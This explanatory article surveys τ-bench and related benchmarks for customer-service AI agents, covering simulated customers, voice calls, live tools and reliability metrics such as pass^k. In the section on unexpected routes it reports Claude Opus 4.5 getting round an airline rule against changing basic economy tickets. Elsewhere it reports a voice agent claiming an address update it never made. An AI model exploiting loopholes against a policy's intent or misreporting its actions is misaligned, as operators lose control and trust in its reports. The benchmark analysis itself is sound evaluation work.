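| Solution | Repairs it | `toggle_airplane_mode()` |
| Assertion | Checks the result | `assert_service_status("connected")` |

A program combines faults from 15 groups, taking at most one from each group so that they don't contradict one another. It then confirms that the combined solution satisfies every assertion and that the problem remains until the last repair. Unlike a handwritten answer key, this check guarantees that every task has a working solution. The program produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose 114 with a balanced mix of problems and difficulty.

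In telecom, the grader uses only the assertions, so the agent passes if the phone works at the end, even if it used a solution that nobody planned. However, the grader may miss unwanted side effects, such as a needless change to a setting that no assertion covers.

GPT-4.1 scored 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. In telecom, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To find out why telecom was hard, Barres and colleagues ran two easier versions. In the first, there was no customer, and the agent controlled the phone itself after receiving a written summary of the problem. Having to work through a customer instead lowered GPT-4.1's score by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. Some of that loss may come from having to discover the problem as well as from guiding the customer, since the summary also told the agent what counted as success. In the second version, the agent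 worked with a customer but received the full list of correct steps. This helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1.

Both models struggled with long tasks as well as with guiding a customer. When working with a customer, they scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. They scored higher when working alone, but this advantage shrank as tasks grew longer.

### τ-Knowledge: rules the agent has to find

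In the retail, airline and telecom domains, the agent starts with all the rules and tools it needs. Real companies spread this information across manuals, product pages and internal notes. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a banking domain in which the agent has to search for what it needs. The bank's knowledge base has 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens, covering staff procedures and products such as savings accounts and credit cards. On average, a task requires information from about 19 documents and takes between nine and ten tool calls. The longest takes 33.

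The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent cannot use one until it finds the page that describes it. An agent that searches badly therefore cannot make some of the required changes, and this failure shows up in the final database.

One customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze the bank cards in it, but the bank's rules and the recent transactions require the agent to cancel one of the cards instead. Another customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the outcome depends on which request the agent handles first. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them.

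The simulated customer also has a partial script. Task authors can specify, for example, that if the agent freezes all three of the customer's cards, the customer finds one in a jacket pocket. This lets them test how an agent responds when circumstances change at a chosen moment.

Shi and colleagues tried several ways of giving agents access to the documents. The best scores for each were:

| Access to the documents | Best score | Model |
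|---|---|---|
| None | about 2% (average of all models) | – |
| All 698 in the prompt | about 12% | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Search by meaning | 24.7% | GPT-5.2 |
| Command line, with the documents as files | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 |
| Only the documents the task needs, in the prompt | 39.7% | Claude Opus 4.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24.7% when it had to search for documents from the command line, 15 points lower than when it received the right ones. Even with the right documents it failed about 60% of tasks, so applying the rules correctly was harder than finding them. The model scored lower when it was given every document at once than when it searched, because the irrelevant documents interfered.

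Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures. The largest group they described, about 23%, involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions. For instance, when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents recommended credit cards without checking the bonuses on other accounts. In about 4% of failures, the agent accepted a false statement that it could have checked. When one customer said the bank had approved all their disputes, many agents paid out the credits although the system still listed a dispute as under review.

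Working from the command line, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly the same on the banking tasks, but GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long. τ-bench scores don't account for speed, although a customer waiting for a reply would notice the difference.

### Scores since then

In March 2026, Sierra introduced τ³-bench, which combined the banking domain, a test of spoken calls named τ-Voice, and corrections to older tasks. By then, the best models completed nearly every telecom task.

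| Domain | Early score | Recent score | Source of recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) | LLM Stats |
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.8% (Claude Opus 4.5, corrected tasks) | Anthropic |
| Telecom | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | LLM Stats |
| Banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | Artificial Analysis |

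The retail and telecom scores come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* and *Tau2 Telecom*, which collect results for many models. The banking scores come from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* as of December 2026, when Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were within a point of the leader. Of the four domains, only banking still leaves strong models much room to improve, although its top score has doubled within a year.

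The early and recent scores are not strictly comparable because testers have changed the simulated customer, the prompts and some of the tasks. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.1 played the customer, that extra instructions warned the agent about its known mistakes, and that an addition to the telecom customer's prompt stopped the customer from ending conversations incorrectly. Models may also have learned the public policies in training, which is why *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) rebrands the airline and retail domains and replaces every policy value. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 49% to 99% in telecom.

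That rebuilt material belongs to a harder test, Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench*, in which an agent has to build a customer-service agent from a company's scattered records. The paper describes reliable customer service as "table stakes" for current models. The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built with the help of an expert engineer. The builders rarely asked for information. In some tasks, 20 to 25 of the requirements were known only to a simulated client, yet no builder asked the client more than four questions. On tasks where the expert's agents scored at least 95%, builders that asked nothing scored 5%, those that asked one question scored 15%, and those that asked two scored 25%.

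### When an agent finds a route nobody expected

Requiring one correct ending is a problem when an agent finds a legitimate ending that the task's author missed. The best-known case is a loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in the airline's policy. The policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, the cheapest kind, and some tasks test whether the agent will refuse a customer who pleads for a change.

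Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reprints part of the model's reasoning about a distressed customer who wanted to postpone a flight by two days. The model noted that basic economy flights cannot be changed, but found a clause under which "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It proposed upgrading the cabin, with the customer paying the difference, and then changing the flights, which the policy allows for every other kind of ticket. In other runs, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this did not count as a modification. The grader failed these attempts because the correct response in the answer key was a refusal.

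Anthropic's launch announcement presents the upgrade as insightful and legitimate, though it says similar behaviour could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. The system card instead describes both methods as loopholes that conflict with the policy's apparent intent, and links them to the model's sympathy for customers in difficulty. In one conversation about a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

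There are reasonable arguments for and against the upgrade route. The policy permits each step, and the customer pays the airline a higher fare. A resourceful human employee might do the same and be praised for it. But the agent could move the customer back to basic economy afterwards, according to the system card, and the customer would then hold a changed basic economy ticket, which the rule against changes was meant to prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, asked in *Claude Opus 4.5* whom an agent in this position should be aligned to. The answer key can't be used to settle that, because it records one author's view of what the airline would want.

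Even the benchmark's own material is inconsistent. In the original paper, Yao and colleagues illustrate the airline domain with a customer who asks to change a basic economy flight. The agent has to reject the request and propose cancelling and rebooking, which is one of the two methods that the system card calls a loophole. The cases may differ in some detail, such as whether the customer was entitled to cancel, but an agent that proposes this method is not clearly violating the policy.

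Anthropic also tested whether clearer rules would change the behaviour. When the policy stated that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification, including indirect ones, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. The earlier failures therefore show that the model resolved an ambiguous rule in the customer's favour, not that it was unable to follow a strict one. A company would want to know this before putting the model in charge of refunds, but a pass or fail mark doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

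The airline domain had other faults too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of its 50 tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys. Anthropic corrected several kinds of fault, including the loopholes, and tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
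| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear equal, but on the corrected ones they are ten points apart. Anthropic fixed everything at once, so it is unclear how much of that gap comes from the loopholes. The company recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy. It sent its corrections to the benchmark's makers, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench* credits Anthropic and an audit by Amazon for many of the fixes in the current version.

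## How closely simulated users and tools resemble real ones

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and the tools act on an invented database. These substitutes make testing cheap, but an agent that does well with a helpful customer and a database that never goes offline may do worse in a real business.

### Realistic behaviour and matching results

Simulator fidelity, or how closely a simulated user resembles real ones, has two parts that need separate checks. The simulator should behave like real users, for instance by leaving out details and losing patience about as often as they do. Agents should also get similar scores and rank in the same order with the simulator as with real users. A company can choose between two agents if the ranking is right, but it also needs accurate scores to decide whether an agent is ready for customers.

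A simulator can produce roughly the right results without behaving like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked both parts with GPT-4o as the τ-bench customer. They compared features of its messages, such as length and politeness, with those of messages from people, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 31.5 for communication style, while separate groups of people scored 87.4 against one another. To compare results, they sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculated an average gap:

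gap = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in band b, N is the total number of tasks, and p is the agent's success rate with the simulator or with people. The gap for GPT-4o was 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. Qwen3-235B matched people's style best, with a score of 60.8, but its gap was larger, at 11.7 points.

*SimEval-IR* (2026) found something similar for rankings in web search. It tested simulated searchers, including simple click models, which predict the results a person will click and do little else. The paper reports that every simulator that took the relevance of results into account ranked ten search systems in nearly the same order as relevance judgements did. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.77, so at least about 88% of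 pairs of systems were in the same order. More realistic simulators tended to rank systems better, but the correlation was at most 0.43 in the pooled data. It reached 0.75 in one collection.

In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw one real and one simulated dialogue and had to pick the real one. They were right over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model had played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when a small model trained for the role had played it. Agents might still score differently with the small model than with people, even though its dialogues are convincing.

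*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes a direct test of rankings. A judge model labels each user reply, and each conversation gets a satisfaction total:

s = accepts + stops − corrections − rejections

The test averages the labelled reactions for each agent, ranks the agents by that average and compares the order with a reference ranking. In the paper's application, the reference came from real users, but the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also labelled their reactions. Any bias in the judge's labels would affect both rankings and could inflate their agreement.

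### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent and using the same grader. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

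When playing the user, most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than real people did. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation made it look worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse results to these four models' trouble following complicated instructions, since they did not behave more like people overall.

One retail task shows where the extra successes could come from. The customer, Daiki Johnson, wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name, postcode and order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The login failed, the participant tried a user ID instead, and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences, wrote that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

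Across Zhou and colleagues' study, people wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as the simulated user. People used words such as "please" and "thanks" in 15.3% of messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also changed its approach more than twice as often as people, who were more likely to complain. The researchers call this an "easy mode" for agents.

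The participants were not real customers, which could have widened or narrowed the 14-point gap. An automated check removed conversations in which people played their part badly, whereas a real business has to serve confusing customers too. But participants were working from a goal written on a card, so they may have misread details that a real customer would know.

Telling a simulator to act more naturally can make it more like real users in some ways and less like them in others. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated when the agent made mistakes, then tested it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. However, the share containing long dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and the gap in results grew from 18 to 29 points.

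Simulated customers are also poor substitutes for people in satisfaction surveys. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants did, by 55% of the rating scale. The participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's grader marked as failures. Some of those grades may still be correct, because a customer can be pleased with a change that company policy forbids.

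### The simulator resembles some customers more than others

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether one simulator can stand in for customers with different backgrounds. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups.

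The agent succeeded in 50% of these tasks with a simulated customer and 45.2% with Americans. These averages are close because larger differences in opposite directions cancelled out. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans on tasks it always failed with the simulator, but only 39% of the time on tasks it passed 60% of the time with the simulator. Across the six levels of success with the simulator, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points.

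Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. The difficulty levels came from only five simulated runs per task, and if an agent failed a task all five times partly through bad luck, its success rate on that task would probably be higher in new runs. With three tasks per level, a single unusual task also has a large effect on that level's results.

The differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks:

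| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

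The difference between the two American dialect groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant. A company that tested its agent only on the simulator would not find out that the agent served older AAVE speakers much worse than other Americans.

Simulated customers can also mislead developers about why conversations fail. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people. Human customers caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, often by being ambiguous or following only part of their instructions. A developer working from the simulated failures might focus on the agent's tool calls, when real customers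 would benefit more from an agent that noticed misunderstandings.

### Changing the simulated customer

A τ-bench score depends partly on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent on all the retail tasks, it scored 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may follow its instructions better, or it may have seen the tasks in training.

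The effect is larger when customers are emotional. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) has 580 tasks in ten domains, including banking and telehealth. Each customer has one of 22 emotions and a level of politeness, urgency and trust. For example, one customer who wants to add a new phone to an account is anxious, in a hurry and sceptical of the agent's answers. The agent fails if the customer gives up before the task is complete.

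| Agent | Qwen3-235B as customer | GLM-5.2 as customer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.9% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.9% | 78.6% |

Both columns used the same tasks and emotions. Changing the model that played the customer raised one agent's score by 22 points and the other's by 27, more than the gap between many competing agents. The rankings changed less, with the same four agents scoring highest with either simulated customer, although the leader changed.

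GLM-5.3 took the lead when a model from its own family played the customer. The lead was only 1.1 points, so that could be chance, but *EIBench* (2026) found a similar bias in a test of how well models manage people's emotions. Each of its two simulators gave a higher score to its own model. EIBench also compared its rankings with the choices of human annotators who had talked to pairs of models. The rank correlations were 0.82 for one simulator and 0.70 for the other, and some models moved several places. These correlations are evidence that simulators get rankings broadly right, but EIBench has no tool-based tasks. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each gave people only one agent to talk to, so neither study can show whether people would rank agents as simulators do.

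Singh and colleagues argue that emotion does not make their simulator unreliable, because a judge model confirmed mistakes by the simulated customer in only 1.1% of failed runs. However, the judge was Qwen3-235B, the same model that had played the customer. It looked for statements that contradicted the customer's instructions, so a customer who followed them but gave unhelpful answers or quit early would pass.

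The scores in the table also don't measure how much emotion matters, because every customer was emotional. The benchmark includes a neutral version of each task that would allow a comparison. Tone seems to have rarely been the problem, since neglect of the customer's feelings stayed below 1.7% of faults, while missing, unnecessary or badly ordered actions made up 25% to 36%, depending on the domain.

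τ-Trait, an earlier extension of τ-bench, varies traits such as impatience and confusion. Singh and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on successful conversations with emotional customers, and these models then improved on τ-Trait and τ-bench as well as on the new benchmark. What they learned therefore carried over to other simulated customers, which makes it less likely that they had merely adapted to one simulator's habits.

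### Customers on the phone

Many customers call instead of typing, and speech adds accents, noise and interruptions. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench into phone calls. GPT-4.1 writes the customer's words and a speech generator reads them aloud in one of seven voices. Both sides send audio in every 200-millisecond step of the simulation, so the customer and the agent can talk over each other. The simulation can pause while GPT-4.1 prepares a reply.

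Ray and colleagues ran each task as both a clean call and a realistic one. The clean calls had American accents, no background noise and no interruptions from the customer. The realistic calls had varied accents, street or indoor noise, coughs, lost audio and customers who interrupted. When the tasks were run in text instead of by voice, GPT-5 completed 85% of them.

| Voice model | Clean calls | Realistic calls | Share of GPT-5's text score kept in realistic calls |
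|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 31% | 26% | 30% |
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 49% | 35% | 42% |
| xAI Grok Voice Agent | 51% | 38% | 45% |

These models date from December 2025 to February 2026. The conference summary of *τ-Voice* attributes the gap between text and voice largely to voice itself, but the comparison also involves different models. GPT-5 could reason at length before answering, which a voice agent can't do without leaving the caller in silence. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, scored 54%, only three points above the best voice model's score on clean calls. Much of the gap may therefore come from voice agents having less time to reason.

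Ray and colleagues added the difficulties of realistic calls to the retail tasks one at a time to measure the effect of each. Accents lowered scores by 10 points on average, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between models, with accents lowering the score of xAI's model by 18 points and Google's by only 1. The accents came from a speech generator, so Ray and colleagues treat these results as indicative.

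Two reviewers examined 91 failed τ-Voice calls to find out who made the first critical error. They blamed the agent for 79% of failures on tasks that text models could do but most voice models failed even in clean calls, and for 90% of failures on tasks that most voice models failed only in realistic calls. These percentages don't describe all τ-Voice failures, because the sample excluded tasks that the text models failed, where a faulty task or simulator might be more common.

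Many calls failed at the start, when the agent misheard a name or email address even though the customer spelled it out. Without the right account, it could do nothing else. In another call, the agent told the customer that it had updated a shipping address but never used the tool to do so.

Ray and colleagues note that the simulated caller is more patient than a real one and has a perfect memory. It also reads a transcript of the agent's words rather than hearing them, so unclear speech would not lower an agent's score. This probably had little effect on the scores, since the reviewers could understand the agent in all 91 calls.

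### Mock tools and live services

The tools in these benchmarks are simulations too. Unlike a real refund system, a τ-bench refund tool responds instantly, never fails and doesn't change over time. The tester can restore the database after each run, so every agent starts with the same data.

Other benchmarks connect agents to working services. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as map searches, in a format that any compatible agent can use.

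*MCP-Universe* (2025) tests agents on 11 real MCP servers in areas such as navigation, financial analysis and 3D design, and includes tasks whose correct answers change over time. According to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026), GPT-5 at high reasoning effort completed 44.16% of the tasks and Grok-4 completed 33.33%. The paper links such failures to unfamiliar tools, which an agent can misuse if their descriptions are ambiguous.

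A live service can test whether an agent handles timeouts, rate limits and changes in data format, which a mock tool usually doesn't. But these events also make scores hard to compare. If one agent runs on Monday and another on Tuesday, the second may score lower only because a server was down, and the tester can't recreate Monday's conditions to check.

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, 2025) packages 70 servers with 527 tools so that every tester can install the same collection. Its 95 tasks require an agent to find the right tools in that collection. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 78.95% of the tasks, while most of the 12 models tested completed 30% to 50%. Packaging keeps the software the same, but some tools draw on data that changes.

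Changing data also makes grading harder. Mo uses a language model as the judge because tasks can have several valid solutions and current answers may differ from older ones. *MCP-Universe* rejects such judges for tasks that need up-to-date knowledge, which they may lack, and checks results by running code. Code is safer when a program can look up the current answer, such as today's share price, but less suitable for requests with many good answers, such as planning a pleasant day out.

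Before an agent goes into use, a mock system is usually the only way to test actions that move money or can't be undone. No airline would let researchers cancel thousands of real bookings to see whether an agent follows the refund policy.

### Why testers still use simulators

Testing agents with real people is slow and expensive. Seshadri and colleagues expected four retail tasks to take a participant 35 to 40 minutes. At that pace, one run of all 165 τ-bench tasks would take about 26 hours of conversation, and comparing ten agents over three runs each would take about 770 hours. Simulated customers can do the same work in parallel whenever a developer changes the agent.

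Simulators also give testers more control. Human customers get tired, learn from earlier tasks and differ from one another, so one agent may get easier customers by chance. A simulator can give every agent the same angry customer or noisy phone line. It also lets researchers change one thing at a time, as Ray and colleagues did with accents and noise.

These advantages matter most for comparisons. A developer comparing a new version of an agent with the old one can accept a simulated customer who is too polite, as long as the politeness helps both versions equally. The comparison can fail if one version is better at getting information from reluctant people, because a simulated customer who volunteers everything would hide that difference.

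Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Testers would report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators and, where possible, checking the results against those from people of varied backgrounds. Comparing simulators is cheaper than collecting human data, but agreement between them is weaker evidence because most of the models Zhou and colleagues tested erred in the same direction.

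## Success once and success every time

An agent that completes 80% of its test runs may fail one run in five on every task, or it may always fail the same fifth of the tasks. Testers tell these cases apart by running each task several times and reporting both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. When k is 1, both equal the average score.

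*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces pass@k, the older of the two metrics, to Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, then the name of an OpenAI model that wrote code. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k along with τ-bench, for work such as customer service that has to go right every time.

### Estimating both from the same runs

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. The estimates are:

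pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(a, k) is 0 if a is smaller than k. The formulas treat every group of k runs as one possible series of attempts. Pass@k is 1 minus the share of groups with no success, and pass^k is the share of groups in which every run succeeds.

For example, an agent might succeed in six of eight runs of a task. If k is 4, there are 70 ways to choose four of those runs. Only two runs failed, so every group of four contains at least one success, and pass@4 is 1. Fifteen of the 70 groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21.

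Counting groups gives the right answer on average if the runs are independent. Raising the success rate to the fourth power is simpler, and here gives 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. That method gives estimates that are too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Any single estimate from counting groups can still be off. The estimate of pass@4 here is 1, but an agent with a true success rate of 0.75 would fail all four runs about once in every 256 sets of four.

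*Beyond Pass@k* recommends making n fairly large relative to k to make the estimate less noisy, and warns against applying the formula to the test cases of a single submission, since these are not separate attempts. *BC-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark for business-management software, runs each task five times and reports pass^5. Because n equals k, a task counts only if all five runs succeed, so a task with four successes scores the same as one with none.

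### Two agents that average 80%

An erratic agent might have a 0.8 chance of success on every task, while a predictable agent always completes the same four tasks in five and always fails the fifth.

| Attempts (k) | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Predictable agent, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
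| 8 | over 0.999 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

A company using the predictable agent can find out which requests it fails, send those to a person because retrying them is pointless, and leave the rest to the agent. No type of request is safe to hand to the erratic agent, but a second attempt will usually fix a failure if somebody notices it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that, given the same request and policy, approves a refund in three attempts out of five and refuses it in the other two. Customers in the same position then get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

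Pass^k does not predict how many mistakes an agent will make. If 1,000 customers each bring one request, drawn evenly from the five types, each agent will fail about 200 of the requests. The agents differ in whether the company can tell in advance which requests they will fail.

A low pass^k can also come from low ability rather than erratic behaviour. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench's tasks to Southeast Asian languages, therefore divides pass^k by the average score. At k = 8 this ratio is 0.21 for the erratic agent and 1 for the predictable one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never completes. This is probably more useful to a company deciding which tasks to delegate.

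### What repeated runs have found

Recent agents score higher on retail tasks than GPT-4o did in 2024, but their scores also fall when they have to succeed repeatedly. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that the score of a small model trained on generated agent tasks fell from 81.6% to 56.1% when it had to succeed on all four attempts. Shi and colleagues have published four-attempt results for τ³-bench's banking domain.

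| Agent and domain | Average score | All k attempts succeed | Expected if every task were equally hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 61.2% | under 25% (k = 8) | 2% | Yao and colleagues |
| LOGIGEN-32B, retail | 81.6% | 56.1% (k = 4) | 44% | *LOGIGEN* |
| GPT-5.2, banking | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) | 0.4% | Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, banking | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) | 2% | Shi and colleagues |

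The fourth column is the average score raised to the power k, which is what an agent would score if it had the same chance of success on every attempt at every task. The banking agents did far better than that, so their successes must be concentrated in tasks that they complete nearly every time. GPT-5.5 kept 55% of its average score over four attempts, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2. Some of the improvement may come from the test conditions, because GPT-5.5 could choose among several ways of searching the bank's documents.

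The banking leaders as of December 2026 are harder to judge. Artificial Analysis gives only an average score for Qwen3.8 Max, 51.3%, so its pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51%. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers also report only an average, often from one run, and that few state how many runs they used.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Success rates climbed over that period, but the models' overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. That score combines consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

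Their measure of outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if half the runs succeed, so an agent that always fails scores 1. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's results, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but ranks fifth of 15 for outcome consistency. The tracker also corrects an error in the preprint, whose formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so figures from before the correction are too low.

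Individual results for the airline tasks show how much this measure can leave out. The table uses Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper describes five runs per task, but these scores are consistent with three, so the last two columns are calculated assuming three runs.

| Model | Average success | Outcome consistency | Tasks with the same result every time | Tasks passed every time |
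|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 19 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 20 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 21 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

Outcome consistency barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but the number of tasks passed every time rose by at least five. GPT-5.5 always passed some tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed, and the formula gives constant failure and constant success the same score. An airline would care a great deal about that change. Rabanser and colleagues are right that agents remain inconsistent, since GPT-5.5 still had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, but "small improvements in reliability" understates the improvement on this benchmark.

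The same property of the formula may partly explain why they found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs, but smaller models may also just fail more consistently.

Repeated runs can reveal differences between coding agents with identical average scores. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results from three attempts per task on a benchmark of demanding software work that also grades code quality. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%, or 33 of 95 tasks. Fable 5 solved the most tasks at least once (pass@3) and the most tasks in all three attempts (pass^3).

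Each of the three models solved 33 tasks; 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 by at least one. If every task had been equally hard and the models' successes independent, the expected numbers would be about 4 and 69. Different models therefore tend to fail on the same tasks, but a team that ran all three and could recognise a good patch would still solve many more tasks than a team that ran one.

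Some agents come close to the predictable pattern. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one group of tasks, so it solved each task either every time or never. On another group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. *DMAIC-Bench* takes this as evidence that failures recur, but an agent that succeeded in two of three attempts on every task would also have a pass^3 of zero. Showing that retries don't help would require a low pass@3.

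### Which measure suits which job

Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for several patches, check them and keep the best. It counts a task as solved if any attempt passes the hidden tests, but a programmer fixing a new bug has no hidden tests and may choose a wrong patch. Each extra attempt also costs money and takes time to review. *BC-Bench*, a coding benchmark, omits pass@k because its intended users don't retry repeatedly.

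A refund desk usually gets one attempt per customer and can't easily take back a payment. The expected number of correct refunds depends on the agent's average score, while pass^k measures the chance that k customers with the same request all get the right result. For Rabanser and colleagues, how reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it working alone.

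Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* describes how the benchmark's makers check their grader, which relies partly on tests that an agent writes for each submission. They run the grader three times on a reference solution and three times on an empty patch. They reject the task if the reference solution's pass^3 is below 1 or the empty patch's pass^3 is above 0. The first rule is suitably strict, but the second, taken literally, catches only an empty patch that passes all three times. Pass@3 would be a better measure for the empty patch, because a single pass already shows that the grader can accept it.

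### When runs are not independent or alike

Both estimators assume that the runs of a task are independent and have the same chance of success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) works out what happens if the runs share some hidden condition, such as a common prompt template or stored data. Let p be the chance of success under a given condition, and R the average of p over all conditions. Then:

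pass^k = average of pᵏ ≥ Rᵏ

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᵏ ≤ 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ

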